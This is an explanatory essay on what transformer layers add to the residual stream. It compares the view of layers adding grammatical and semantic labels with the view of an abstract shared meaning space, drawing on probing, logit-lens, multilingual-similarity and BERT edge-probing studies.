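# What transformer layers add to a token's vector: grammatical and semantic labels, or an abstract space of meaning

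## What does a transformer carry from layer to layer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers or close relatives of the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. A transformer turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Training adjusts the network to improve its predictions, but nobody chooses what the revised numbers stand for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the vectors contain.

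People commonly describe what a transformer carries from layer to layer in two ways. In the first, the layers add labels to a word, such as verb, plural, or the financial sense of "bank". In the second, the layers move the vector away from the specific word and into an abstract space of meaning, which different wordings and even different languages share. Testing either description takes some knowledge of how a transformer works, most of which can be illustrated with a single short sentence.

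### Three words through the layers

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses the example "Michael Jordan plays", which a good model should continue with "basketball". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some models from 2026 have more than 200,000. Suppose each of the three words is one token.

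The model starts by looking up each token's embedding, which is a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so "Jordan" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about basketball as in one about the Middle East. In the largest GPT-2 model, each embedding has 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text, while many later models use position only in the attention step.

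A transformer carries one vector at each position from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it twice. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

The attention block moves information between positions through several attention heads working in parallel. At the position of "plays", a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, then adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at "plays". In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the output of one head at position i as the sum of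 α_ij · x_j · W_OV over all positions j ≤ i. Here α_ij is the weight on position j, and the matrix W_OV determines which part of the vector x_j the head moves to position i.

The condition j ≤ i means that information flows only from left to right in GPT-style (decoder-only) models. The vector at "Jordan" can take in information from "Michael", but not the reverse. A lot of information flows in the permitted direction. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links into the 101st token (8 heads in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

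The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP ("multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list that is typically four times as long, passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long list are the neurons. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this can be treated as a kind of memory lookup, in which each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the stream and, when it responds, adds its own fixed vector.

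In Beckmann and Butlin's simplified account of the example, an attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP blocks there combine the two names into a representation of the athlete and add associated facts, including that he plays basketball. Another head carries those facts to the position of "plays", where they raise the score of "basketball". A real model spreads this work over many heads and layers, and the account leaves out everything the model does with grammar.

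### The update equation

All of this fits into one line:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the residual stream at one position after layer l, and h_(l−1) is the stream at the same position one layer earlier. The output of the layer's attention block, summed over its heads, is a_l, and the output of its MLP block is m_l. All four are vectors of the same length. The first stream vector, h_0, is the token embedding (plus the position vector, if the model adds one), and the last is h_L, where L is the number of layers. In most models the MLP block works on the stream after the attention output is added, so m_l depends on a_l. Both blocks take as input a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, but the stream itself is not rescaled between layers.

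Nothing in the equation overwrites h_(l−1), so whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and heads do this. Every component also takes its input from the stream and affects later components only through it, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition.

Layers add vectors to a word's embedding, which is consistent with both the label picture and the picture of an abstract space of meaning. The sum can end up far from the original embedding if the added vectors are large or cancel it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that in models that normalize before each block, the stream grows in magnitude with depth, so the share of any one layer shrinks. The original embedding's share presumably shrinks too.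 Which picture is right depends on what the added vectors contain.

After the last layer comes the unembedding. The model normalizes h_L and multiplies it by a matrix W_U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are scores, called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

If the model predicts well, it gives "basketball" a high probability at the position of "plays". It then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

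Some models of 2026 no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a leading Chinese open-weight model, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel ones. Its update is X_(l+1) = B X_l + C F(A X_l), where X_l holds the parallel streams, F is the layer, A combines the streams into the layer's input, C distributes its output among them, and B mixes the streams. The entries of B are non-negative and each row and column sums to one, which keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists other variations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, sorts its 93 layers into eight groups and learns how much to take from each instead of adding everything with equal weight. GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice. Plain stacks are still in use, including in a 33-billion-parameter coding model of October 2026. Researchers have done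 much of their measuring on GPT-2, Llama, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, which all use the plain sum, so the results may not all carry over to the newer designs.

### From this token to the next

People often call any of the vectors h_l an "embedding" or a "contextual embedding", which causes confusion. The token embedding h_0 of "Jordan" is a fixed entry in a table, while the stream at "Jordan" after twenty layers depends on everything to its left. Elhage and colleagues avoid the word for later vectors partly because part of the stream often holds information about other tokens.

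What the residual stream contains is fairly clear at the first and last layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns the stream into a prediction of the next token.

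Training causes this change. At every position, it rewards the model for the probability it gave to the token that came next, and h_L affects that probability only through W_U. So the final vector at "plays" has to lie where W_U gives "basketball" a high score. Information that "plays" is a third-person singular verb is useful at that point only insofar as it helps predict the next word. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) compares this to a deadline, because the more layers a model uses on something that resembles the current token, the fewer it has left to produce the next one.

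Earlier layers have less need than the final layer to represent the next word. The stream at "Jordan" has to produce a prediction for the word after "Jordan", but later positions also use it through attention, and a rich description of who Jordan is may be more useful to them than a guess at the next word. Only the final vector h_L is used solely for prediction, because no attention block comes after it. A model can therefore keep a rich description of the current token through most of its layers and still end with a prediction.

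Unembedding is also not just the reverse of embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, so "Barack" gives "Obama" rather than "Barack". GPT-2 uses one matrix for both steps, but many other models learn a separate matrix for each.

### How BERT differs

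Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. BERT is not a text generator, and its attention runs in both directions, so the vector at each position can draw on the whole passage.

Predicting the next word would be no challenge for a network that can see it, so Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to fill in blanks. They chose 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. In 80% of those cases they replaced the token with a special mask symbol, in 10% with a random token, and in the remaining 10% they left it alone. The model then had to name the original token from the final vector at that same position. (They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text.)

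Older results about BERT may not apply to GPT-style models. In "She sat on the bank of the river", BERT can use "river" to settle the sense of "bank" at the position of "bank" itself. A GPT-style model cannot, since "river" comes later, so it has to leave the sense open there or resolve it at a later position. The models are also trained for different goals. BERT's final vector has to identify the token at its own position, while GPT's has to identify the next token. If BERT's last layers still describe the current word, that fits its training goal and tells us little about the last layers of GPT.

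BERT also normalizes after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalizes before each block, as Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. BERT's update has the form norm(h + a), followed by norm(h + m), so every step rescales the entire sum. As a result, its vectors stay bounded in size, and the final vector is only loosely an embedding plus a list of additions.

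### Instruments for reading the stream

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this word is a plural" or "this text is about basketball". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the residual stream, given by a vector f of length one. The dot product f · h measures how strongly the property is present in h. On that assumption, the stream at "Jordan" is roughly a weighted sum of many such directions. These directions need not line up with individual entries of the vector. Rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect that entry number 412 means anything by itself. A stream can also hold more features than it has entries if the directions overlap slightly and only a few features are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. The idea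 that features are directions is a useful working assumption, but it may not always hold.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's internal vectors. To look for parts of speech, the researcher collects many vectors from one layer, along with the correct tag for each word, and fits a matrix that maps vectors to tags. If the matrix also predicts tags well in new sentences, the layer holds the information in an accessible form. Vigneaux and colleagues look for grammatical structure with a type of probe that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It uses a matrix B that projects each word's vector down to 64 numbers, fitted so that the squared distance between two words, |B(h_i − h_j)|², approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the smallest GPT-2, the probe does best after the attention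 block of the eighth of twelve layers, where it recovers about 78% of the links in the tree. Probes can't show whether the model uses the information they find.

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers intervene by changing a vector while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. They can delete a feature with unit direction f from a vector h by replacing h with h − (f · h)f, or strengthen it by adding a multiple of f. They can also patch in a vector saved from another text. Suppose a researcher replaced the middle-layer vector at "Jordan" with the one at "Woods" from "Tiger Woods plays". If the model then answered "golf", the patched vector carried information that identified the athlete or his sport. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a finer patch, which measures how much of a vector lies along two chosen directions,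 swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest unchanged. Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but a large enough change can produce a vector unlike any that occurs in ordinary use, and the response may then be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name the property in advance. It is a second network, trained on a large collection of a model's vectors, that rewrites each vector h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a long list of strengths, s = ReLU(W_enc h + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the matching dictionary direction and adds up the results. Training rewards a close reconstruction of h and penalizes the use of many features at once. Someone then names each feature by looking at the texts in which it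 is active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool. But an SAE can only return a sum of separate features, plus an unexplained remainder, so its output is weak evidence that the model itself is organized that way.

The logit lens takes the model's own output step and applies it early. In place of the final vector h_L it uses the vector from a middle layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

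The logit lens produces a ranking of vocabulary tokens for every layer. nostalgebraist introduced it on GPT-2, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early layers favoured "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and the later ones settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", which is the wrong word but the right kind of word. The method assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which isn't always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B it gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. Later lenses correct for this. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) use one with a learned adjustment at each layer in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, while the Jacobian lens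 measures a vector's average effect on the words the model may produce now or later. Even where the logit lens works, it shows only candidate next tokens, so a grammatical property that has no token of its own could be plainly present in the stream and never appear in the ranking.

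## What do the two pictures claim, and where do their predictions differ?

Each layer adds vectors to the stream, but the update equation doesn't specify what those vectors contain. The label picture and the abstract-space picture are two accounts of their contents. People usually state both so loosely that they hardly conflict, so we first need to state them precisely enough to test.

### A word with notes attached

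Tim Lee and Sean Trott give the clearest version of the label picture in their 2023 explainer for general readers, *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. They follow the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" through an imaginary two-layer model. The first layer marks "wants" and "cash" as verbs, since either could also be a noun, and Lee and Trott draw these labels as notes in brackets after the words. The second layer adds notes that "bank" means a financial institution and that "his" refers to John. Lee and Trott then imagine a 96-layer model, as deep as GPT-3, working on a 1,000-word story. By layer 60, the vector for "John" might carry the note "main character, male, married to Cheryl, cousin of Donald", along with his home state, his present location and his search for a missing wallet.

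As a formula, the stream at one position after layer l is

h_l = e + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_K v_K

Here e is the token embedding, each v_k is a fixed label vector such as "verb", and w_k is the weight that the layers up to l have given that label. The vectors for "wants" and "cash" start from different embeddings but receive the same "verb" vector.

Without further conditions, this formula can fit any stream vector, provided there are as many linearly independent label vectors as the stream has entries. The label picture needs at least four restrictions to rule anything out: a label vector has to be the same for every word it applies to, its weight has to track whether the property holds, only a few labels can be active at once, and e has to stay in the sum.

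Lee and Trott's account is less strict than this. They call their model purely hypothetical, and they allow that some facts about John might sit in the vectors for "Cheryl", "Boise" or "wallet" instead. They compare the vector to scratch space, where later layers can modify earlier notes as well as read them. They also expect the later layers to work on the passage as a whole, which brings their account closer to the other picture.

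The best clue to the meaning of "bank" here is "cash". Like "river" in the earlier example, it comes after "bank", so a GPT-style model can't use it when processing "bank". The model would have only weak hints at that point, such as "his", since "his bank" more often refers to a financial bank than a riverbank.

Rivière and Trott (2025) later studied word senses in real models in *Start Making Sense(s)*, using Pythia, a family of English models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose sentences in which the clue comes before the ambiguous noun, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the distance between the noun's two vectors and compared it with people's ratings, on a five-point scale, of how related the two uses were. At the best layer, distance explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the smallest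 model and 60% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, against a human benchmark of 64%.

They also found two attention heads in the third layer of the smallest model that attend from the noun back to the clue. Zeroing the matrices that direct those heads hurt performance clearly more than zeroing those of other heads in the layer. In a model with 410 million parameters, disabling six such heads made very little difference, perhaps because other heads do the same thing. So context moves the vector for "lamb" towards one of its senses, partly through attention, as both pictures imply. But the distance between two vectors can't show whether the model attached a "meat" label to "lamb" or moved its vector to a representation of dinner.

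### Meaning without the wording

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the clearest popular statement of the abstract-space picture. It describes "a shared abstract space where meanings exist" and where thinking can happen before the model translates the result into a particular language. The evidence comes from asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Anthropic claims only that Claude "sometimes" works in such a space.

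Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, give a more formal version. Let M be the function that turns an input into a middle-layer vector. If inputs x and y have the same meaning, then

M(x) ≈ M(y)

This should hold for an English sentence and its Chinese translation, for "5+3" and "five plus three", and for a picture and its caption. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates meaning from regions that specialize in sight, hearing and so on. Wu and colleagues contrast their hypothesis with a model that processes each kind of input in its own subspace.

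Taken literally, with a middle-layer vector that depends on meaning and nothing else, the claim can't be true of every position at once. In a plain transformer, everything the later layers compute comes from the streams that the middle layers hand on. If those streams held only meaning, the later layers could not tell whether to continue in French or in English. Nor could the model repeat a sentence word for word. Any model that does these things has to carry some information about form through every layer. A more defensible version of the abstract-space picture is therefore

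h_l = g(meaning) + r(form)

where g is the same for every wording and language, and r is either small or confined to directions that the computations on meaning ignore.

This is also a sum, so the two pictures are closer than their slogans suggest. They still differ on whether the token's own embedding remains the base of the sum, whether g describes a word or a thought, and whether g breaks up into labels a linguist would recognize.

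### Six points on which they can disagree

| Question | Label picture | Abstract-space picture |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vector still identify its token? | Yes, at every layer | Weakly or not at all in the middle layers |
| What is its content about? | The word at that position and its role | The passage so far, or the idea it expresses |
| Does the content match linguists' categories? | Yes: part of speech, number, word sense | Not necessarily |
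| What happens to wording and language? | They stay, next to the labels | They fade in the middle and return near the output |
| Do the coordinates stay fixed? | Yes: "verb" is one direction at all depths | The middle layers may have their own, common to all languages |
| Do layers erase anything? | Only to correct a mistake | Yes, they remove or shrink details of form |

A model could match one column in some rows and the other column in the rest. For example, it could keep every token readable while also holding a summary of the passage, or use one direction for "verb" throughout without representing most other categories in a grammar book. People often add to the label picture a prediction about the order in which grammatical labels appear, but the formula doesn't require any particular order.

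Some rows also separate the pictures better than others. Lee and Trott's note about the missing wallet concerns the story as much as the word "John", so finding facts about the passage in the vector for a name would do little to distinguish the pictures. The last word of "John wants his bank to cash the" is a better test, because "the" has almost no meaning of its own and a label such as "definite article" would not help the model continue with "check". On either picture, the final vector at this position has to be useful for predicting the next word. The pictures differ on whether, in earlier layers, the stream at this position remains a description of "the" with additions or becomes a representation of someone wanting a bank to pay out money.

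### "Bank" and "banque"

Researchers often look for an abstract space by checking whether a word or sentence and its translation have similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A toy model with four coordinates shows how this check can mislead.

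Let the coordinates stand for the token "bank", the token "banque" (French for the financial kind of bank), the label "noun" and the label "finance". If the layers add both labels with weight w, the vectors are

bank = (1, 0, w, w)

banque = (0, 1, w, w)

Their dot product is 2w², and each has a squared length of 1 + 2w², so

cosine similarity = 2w² / (1 + 2w²)

With no labels (w = 0), the similarity is 0. With labels of weight 1 it is 2/3, and with weight 3 it is 18/19, or about 0.95. The model has only added labels, as the label picture requires, but the two words seem to converge on a single point of meaning. The first two coordinates have not changed, so a probe that subtracts the second from the first gets 1 for "bank" and −1 for "banque" at any w. However, each block works on a rescaled copy of the stream. At weight 3, dividing by the vector's length shrinks the token's coordinate from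 1 to about 0.23, so it would be harder to read in a noisy network, though still there.

Low similarity can mislead in the same way. If the token coordinates have size 3 and the labels have weight 1, two words with the same labels in the same places have a similarity of only 2/11.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found something like the readable token coordinates in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They trained a classifier at each of its 16 layers to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in. The classifiers' F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at every other. Martins and Dunn note that this doesn't rule out shared conceptual content in the same layers, and the toy model has both that content and readable token coordinates.

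Similarity may also be high because all the vectors in a layer share something unrelated to meaning. Suppose every word in the toy model also has the value 5 on an extra coordinate. With labels of weight 1, "bank" and "banque" now have a similarity of 0.96. But "bank" and the French "arbre" (tree), which has its own token coordinate and shares only the "noun" label, have a similarity of 0.95. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports this pattern in trained models, where similarity rises in the middle layers for random pairs of Finnish and English sentences in the same way as for translations.

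Wu and colleagues guard against this by using a relative test. They ask whether x is closer to its translation y than to an unrelated sentence u in the same language as y:

sim(M(x), M(y)) > sim(M(x), M(u))

This is a better test of shared meaning, but it doesn't settle which picture is right. If layers only add labels, the vector for "bank" can still be closer to the one for "banque" than to the one for "arbre", because "bank" and "banque" share a "finance" label even though each vector keeps its own token's identity.

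Cosine similarity can also miss a real match. Suppose French had its own pair of coordinates for "noun" and "finance". "Bank" and "banque" would then be perpendicular whatever the weights, but the distance from "bank" to "money" could still equal the distance from "banque" to "argent". *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a match in distances and neighbours "similarity", and uses "alignment" for the stronger case in which the same directions carry the same information. The abstract-space picture could mean either, but only alignment would let a probe for "finance" trained on English work on French, or let later layers use the same weights for both languages.

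### A network that accumulates and abstracts

Doshi and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which the layers keep adding information, yet translations still become more alike towards the middle layers. They start with artificial languages in which each sentence is generated as a tree. Symbols at the top stand for abstract content, and rules expand them step by step into tokens at the bottom. Two languages share the upper rules but have their own lower rules and symbols, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree but different words.

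For such languages there is an exact method for predicting the next token, called belief propagation. It works up the tree from the tokens, calculating at each level how probable each hidden symbol is, and then works down again towards the next token. Doshi and colleagues give each step its own layer. On the way up, the vector after layer k is

h^(k) = (u^(1), u^(2), …, u^(k))

where u^(ℓ) lists the probabilities for the hidden symbol at level ℓ. Each layer appends a block and leaves the old ones alone, much like someone adding notes. Yet the vectors for translations become more similar as the blocks for the shared levels arrive, and less similar again once the network works down to the words of one language. The similarity never becomes perfect, because the blocks about wording stay in the vector until the downward steps have used them.

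Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages showed the same rise and fall. The match was best when the theoretical network halved each block at every step after its use, so there is some fading of used blocks. The theory also implies that subtracting the part of a layer's vector that is linearly predictable from the previous layer should expose the newer, more abstract part. In both the toy transformers and two pretrained language models, this subtraction made the vectors for translations more similar at intermediate depths.

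This model doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. Its blocks are separate and mostly persistent, as in the label picture, but they describe larger and larger stretches of the sentence instead of the word, and their upper levels are common to both languages. When no training sentence mixed the two languages, their representations were similar but not aligned, and extra data did not bring them into the same coordinates. Natural languages are much messier than a fixed tree, and Doshi and colleagues assumed the shared upper levels at the outset, so the result is best taken as proof that both pictures can be true at once, and as weaker evidence that both are true of a large language model.

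### Does addition prove the label picture?

Layers add their outputs to the stream, much as a reader adds notes to a text, but this design alone does not show that the outputs are labels.

One can build a transformer that works this way. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for setting a transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out a chosen algorithm. In these constructions, a layer typically adds only to entries of the vector that are still zero, so each entry gets its value once and every later layer can use it. Yang and colleagues compare the result to a straight-line program, a list of instructions without loops in which each line defines something new. One could program Lee and Trott's example this way, with one entry for "verb", another for "financial institution" and so on.

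But Yang and colleagues add the condition that there is no need to keep the vector short. Perpendicular codes for k categories need at least k entries. GPT-2 has at least 30 times as many tokens as entries, so it can't even give each token its own entry. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, which hints that these neurons delete information from the stream. They suspect that crowding causes this.

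The *Cookbook* also has a recipe for the reverse of note-taking. An MLP block can always cancel the stream it adds to. For any number x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so two extra neurons for each entry are enough to calculate −x. If the block outputs f(x) − x, the addition gives

x + (f(x) − x) = f(x)

and the old vector is gone. This takes 2d neurons for a vector of length d, which is half of what a typical MLP block has. (The construction leaves out normalization.) The same architecture can therefore keep everything or replace everything, and only training determines which it does.

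Adding a vector can change what a token's vector represents. Lee and Trott describe work at Brown University on a 24-layer GPT-2 that had to name the capital of Poland. From layer 16 to layer 19, the model's leading guess was "Poland". At layer 20 the MLP block added a vector, and the guess became "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to "China" gave "Beijing". Written as an addition, the vector looks like a label meaning "capital of", but its effect is to replace one word with another.

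John Hewitt, whose tree probe came up earlier, has a more general objection to the shortcut. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, he questions the claim by Elhage and colleagues that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". The stream is linear in the outputs of all earlier blocks, because it is their sum, each with weight 1. But a network with no residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the others. If being such a sum were enough to make transformers deeply linear, every neural network would be deeply linear too.

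The sum also doesn't make the effects of a change predictable. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 will not simply be the old one plus v, because every block in between receives a different input and responds nonlinearly. The effect of adding a label therefore depends on the rest of the vector. For example, suppose a neuron in the toy model computes ReLU(noun + finance − 1). Adding the "finance" label raises its output from 0 to 1 if the word is already marked as a noun, but otherwise leaves it at 0.

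One of Hewitt's supporting points applies to fewer models than he suggests. He argues that an MLP's output is not even a linear combination of its neurons' output vectors, because a normalization step follows. This holds for designs that normalize a block's output, but GPT-2 and many later models normalize the input instead. His main argument doesn't depend on this point.

Hewitt accepts that next-token scores are linear in the last layer's vector, and he thinks residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions that pass information along by addition. That might be why adding a concept's vector often changes a model's output in the intended way. But he regards that effect as an experimental finding, and wants researchers to judge the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and added concept vectors by how well they work, not by whether they match the architecture.

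## Do grammatical labels appear in the order a linguist would expect?

Before neural networks became standard, programs for analyzing text usually worked as a pipeline. One component tagged each word with its part of speech, a parser used the tags to find the grammatical structure, and later components used that structure to work out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. The label picture's formula doesn't require a transformer's layers to add labels in any particular order. But if the layers add the labels that linguists use, one might expect the simple ones to come first, because the others depend on them.

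In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found this order in BERT, at least on average. Researchers have since argued about how much of the order comes from BERT and how much comes from how it is measured.

### The pipeline in BERT

Tenney and colleagues used a method called edge probing. They ran each sentence through BERT, keeping its weights fixed, and passed the vectors from one or two spans to a small classifier, which labeled the span or the relation between the two spans. The classifier had no access to the other words, so any information it used about the context must already have been in those vectors. The sentence "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board" illustrates most of the eight tasks.

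| Task | What the classifier should find |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | "join" is a verb |
| Constituents | "the board" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "board" is the object of "join" |
| Named entities | "Pierre Vinken" is a person |
| Semantic roles | Vinken does the joining, and the board is what he joins |
| Coreference | "Vinken" and a later "he" are the same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | Vinken has certain properties of an agent, such as acting on purpose |
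| Relation classification | two nouns stand in a relation such as cause and effect |

To find where in the network a task's information lies, Tenney and colleagues gave the classifier a weighted mixture of all the layers:

γ (s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + … + s_L h_L)

Training sets the scale γ and the weights s_l separately for each task. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they define an average layer number, which the paper calls the centre of gravity:

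centre of gravity = 0·s_0 + 1·s_1 + … + L·s_L

A high value means the classifier relies mostly on late layers. The information may still have appeared earlier, since a classifier relies more on a later layer if the property is easier to read there.

The other measure, the expected layer, is about when the score improves. It takes a series of classifiers, one with access to layer 0 only, one with layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Score(l) is the score with layers 0 to l, the gain from layer l is Δ_l = Score(l) − Score(l−1), and

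expected layer = (1·Δ_1 + 2·Δ_2 + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L)

Suppose a three-layer model scores 80% at layer 0 and 90%, 94% and 96% at layers 1, 2 and 3. The gains are 10, 4 and 2 points, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×2)/16 = 1.5.

In BERT-large, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. This is the order of the classical pipeline, though nobody had trained BERT to follow it.

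Some other results fit the label picture less well. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports that the classifier gets 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, before any layer has run. No context has reached the vectors yet, so the classifier predicts these tags from the word alone. The expected layer doesn't count them because its sums start at layer 1. If the full model reached 97%, for example, the expected layer for parts of speech would describe only the remaining 8 percentage points, presumably the words whose tag depends on context. Most part-of-speech information would then be in e, the token embedding, rather than in what the layers add.

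Semantic information also has no clear location. For proto-roles and relation classification, the mixing weights are close to equal and the score improves over nearly all the layers. The expected layer can hide this because it is an average. Equal gains at all 24 layers of BERT-large would give an expected layer of 12.5, and so would a sudden jump split evenly between layers 12 and 13.

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the layers, and some of them break the order. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat easily". The classifier first labels "toronto" as a place, then switches to an organization, the baseball team, over layers 3 to 7. But its label for "toronto" as the thing "he" smoked is already stable by layer 2 or 3. The semantic role is therefore resolved before the entity type, the reverse of the order in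 the paper's summary.

In "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical", the classifier first labels "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changes to proper noun over layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changes from date to organization in layers 4 and 5, as if China Today were a broadcaster. The classifier identifies China Today as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9. The part of speech, supposedly the first step of the pipeline, is still changing while the entity type changes.

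These are two chosen examples, and the label picture allows later layers to correct a mistake. They also don't show that BERT removed the "place" label from "toronto". The classifier for layer 7 uses a mixture of all the layers up to 7, so it still has the older vectors, and the newer ones may outweigh them. The expected layer is also a poor way to detect labels that fade, because a classifier that keeps the early layers will rarely get worse when it receives another one.

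Any probe may also read a label that the model doesn't use. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) found that a probe could read one grammatical relation from a model's vectors much more often than the model answered questions about it correctly.

### How much of a tag is just the word?

A probe can score well on parts of speech without finding anything like a "noun" label. If it can tell which word a vector belongs to, it can memorize each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every context, and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying words and memorizing their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy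 on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from just before BERT that used a recurrent network instead of a transformer. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On a syntactic task, the same kind of probe scored higher on the nonsense version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). The nonsense rule attached each word to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence, depending on which word it was.

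This also affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer gets slightly more tags right than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better only because it is closer to the word itself, whose identity is a strong clue to its tag. A probe on an untrained network built on ELMo's word representations gets 96.3%, almost as much as the second layer, although that network has learned nothing about grammar from context. Parts of speech could appear early in BERT for a similar reason, especially since 89% of the tags are readable before the first layer.

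*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks, which is that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Under that assumption, a probe should be able to learn random tags from any representation. The paper's method, which uses a prompt to get the tags out of the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method the paper compares, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

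That assumption is hard to defend, because a probe can't memorize a word's tag unless it can recognize the word from its vector. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends partly on the vectors. If words become harder to identify in deeper layers, that accuracy will fall, and selectivity will rise even if the layers add no grammatical information. So ELMo's second layer may represent parts of speech better than the first, or it may just make words harder to identify. Control tasks show that accuracy isn't enough to determine which layer a label belongs to, but selectivity isn't enough on its own either.

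### Short spans and long ones

The tasks in the pipeline also differ in how much text they cover. A name is usually a few words long, while a pronoun can be many words away from the person it refers to. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, asked whether this difference could explain the order. They measured context length, the number of tokens from the start of the first span to the end of the last. Using seven of the tasks on BERT-base, they found that the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification rises as they include examples with longer contexts.

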